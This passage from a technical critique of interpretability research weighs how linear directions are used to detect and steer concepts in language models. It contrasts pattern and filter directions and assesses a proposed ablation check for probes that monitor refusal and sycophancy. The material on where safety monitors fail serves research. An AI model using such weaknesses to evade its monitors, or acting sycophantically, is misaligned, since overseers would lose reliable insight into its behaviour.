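Another of their tests is weaker evidence than it appears. They collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose hidden states lay on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. Steering towards the labelled side raised accuracy on these questions from 0 to 0.21. But accuracy could not have fallen, because every answer started out wrong. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that dropped its wrong answer and guessed at random among the other nine would score about 0.11.

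#### Whether question format could explain the contrast

Hong and colleagues argue that the direction captures reasoning because it separates the two sides across formats, subjects and languages. Their data do support this for the answer format, which occurs on both sides:

| | Reasoning | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, reasoning half | MMLU-Pro, memory half; C-Eval |
| Open answer | GSM8K, MGSM | PopQA |

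This resembles Devbunova's crossed design. A probe that detected only answer options would put both halves of MMLU-Pro on the same side. Language is also a poor explanation for the split, since both sides include questions in English and other languages.

Numerals are harder to rule out. In the paper's opening illustration, all three reasoning questions contain numerals (one is a German word problem about 90 geraniums), and none of the three memory questions do. GPT-4o may well have given higher scores to questions that look like calculations. If so, its scores would follow the same surface pattern as the direction.

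The paper's examples of errors fit this explanation. Hong and colleagues print two memory questions that fell on the reasoning side. One asks about the speed of a "4-G network", and the other about the speed of a sound wave with frequency "4f". Both look quantitative, although neither needs a calculation. Two examples prove little, but a researcher could easily test the explanation by writing memory questions full of numbers, such as questions about dates, and reasoning problems with no numbers, and seeing which side each falls on.

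The gains from steering don't show whether the direction represents mathematical ability or a surface pattern. Steering a base model towards text with many numbers could make it work through more calculations, which would raise its accuracy on GSM8K even if the direction represented only how mathematics problems look.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

The best direction for detecting a concept is often a poor one for changing it. Fel and colleagues explain why with a distinction that Haufe and colleagues introduced in brain imaging in 2014. In simplified form, write a hidden state as

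$$h=z\,v+r ,$$

where $z$ measures how much of the concept is present, $v$ is the vector that the concept adds, and $r$ is everything else. If $z$ varies independently of $r$, there are two directions of interest:

$$\text{pattern: }\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}=v,\qquad \text{filter: } w\propto\Sigma^{-1}v .$$

The pattern is the direction along which the hidden state moves when the concept changes. The filter is the direction of the best linear detector of that concept. It depends on $\Sigma$, the covariance of the hidden states, because a good detector gives less weight to dimensions that vary for other reasons. The two are the same if the hidden states vary equally in all directions.

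Suppose a concept adds $v=(1,1)$, and the noise is independent in the two dimensions, with variance 9 in the first and 1 in the second. The filter is then proportional to $(1/9,\,1)$, or equivalently $(1, 9)$, because the second dimension is much less noisy. If the noise is normally distributed, the directions compare as follows.

| Direction | AUC as a detector | What the concept still adds after ablation |
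|---|---|---|
| Pattern, (1, 1) | 0.67 | (0, 0) |
| Filter, (1, 9) | 0.77 | (0.88, −0.10) |

The filter detects the concept better, but removing it leaves most of the concept's effect on the first number. A new probe on the remaining hidden states would still get an AUC of 0.58, which is better than guessing. Removing the pattern leaves no information about the concept that a linear probe could use.

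Fel and colleagues found a large practical difference between the best linear detector and DiffMean in an image experiment. They trained a classifier to tell land birds from water birds on pictures whose background always matched the kind of bird, and penalised it for relying on the direction for the background. When the penalised direction was the best linear detector, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was about 61 to 63%, depending on the classifier. It was above 94% with DiffMean.

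DiffMean gives the concept's pattern when the contrast is balanced and only the concept varies systematically. Fel and colleagues came close to such a contrast by showing the same 64 birds on both backgrounds. RepBench's positive and negative examples usually come from different benchmarks, so its DiffMean directions are patterns for which benchmark an example comes from, and the capability may be only a small part of that difference.

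The distinction also affects the choice of readout. Logistic regression is fitted to detect the target, so it may steer worse than DiffMean even when its AUC is higher. A sparse autoencoder contains both kinds of direction. The encoder computes how active each feature is and acts as a filter, while the decoder rebuilds the hidden state and acts as a pattern. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify what to change.

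### Whether the model needs the direction

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to change the output, while ablating it tests whether the model depends on it. An independent researcher has proposed making ablation a standard check for probes that monitor safety. The proposal is based on a small set of experiments on four model families and two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy, using directions from DiffMean and logistic regression.

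In those experiments, every direction could steer the model, but removing one often didn't have the expected effect. In Llama-3, removing the DiffMean direction reduced sycophancy, while removing the logistic regression direction had no measurable effect. Fel and colleagues' distinction would predict this. Another model gave the opposite result, which the researcher attributes to a confound in its DiffMean direction.

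The proposed check has four steps:

1. Fit an ordinary DiffMean direction. Fit a second one after removing the direction along which texts of the same class vary most, in case that variation reflects a confound such as length or formality.
2. Compare the two. If their cosine is at least 0.80, use the ordinary direction, and otherwise use the second.
3. Remove the chosen direction at every token and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
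4. Accept the direction only if the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero on the expected side.

This procedure accepted a direction in 17 of 22 test cases and raised an alarm in the other five. The researcher reports that all 22 decisions were correct, but the threshold of 0.80 comes from the same data. Cosines in these experiments fell either below about 0.55 or above 0.92, so any threshold in between would have given the same decisions, and nobody can tell from these cases how well 0.80 would work elsewhere. The account also contradicts itself by giving an AUC of at least 0.91 for every direction but listing one at 0.49.

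A failed ablation doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the direction, because later layers can sometimes rebuild what the researcher removed. The comparison in the first two steps can also miss the confound that matters most for benchmark data. If every positive text ends with the same instruction and no negative text does, the instruction doesn't vary within either class. Removing the largest variation within the classes would leave it in place, and the cosine could be close to 1.

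To apply the check to a capability, a researcher would remove a direction for mathematical reasoning and measure accuracy on mathematics problems and on unrelated tasks. The choice of problems would matter as much as it does for probes. In the worked case with the direction (1, 3), ablation changes a text with both properties from (1, 3) to (0, 0). This removes both the capability and the surface pattern, so the direction passes the check. But a text with only the capability changes from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.3) and keeps nine tenths of the capability. To detect this, the researcher would need problems that require mathematics but don't look like mathematics problems, such as the caterer's calculation in the long message about a wedding.
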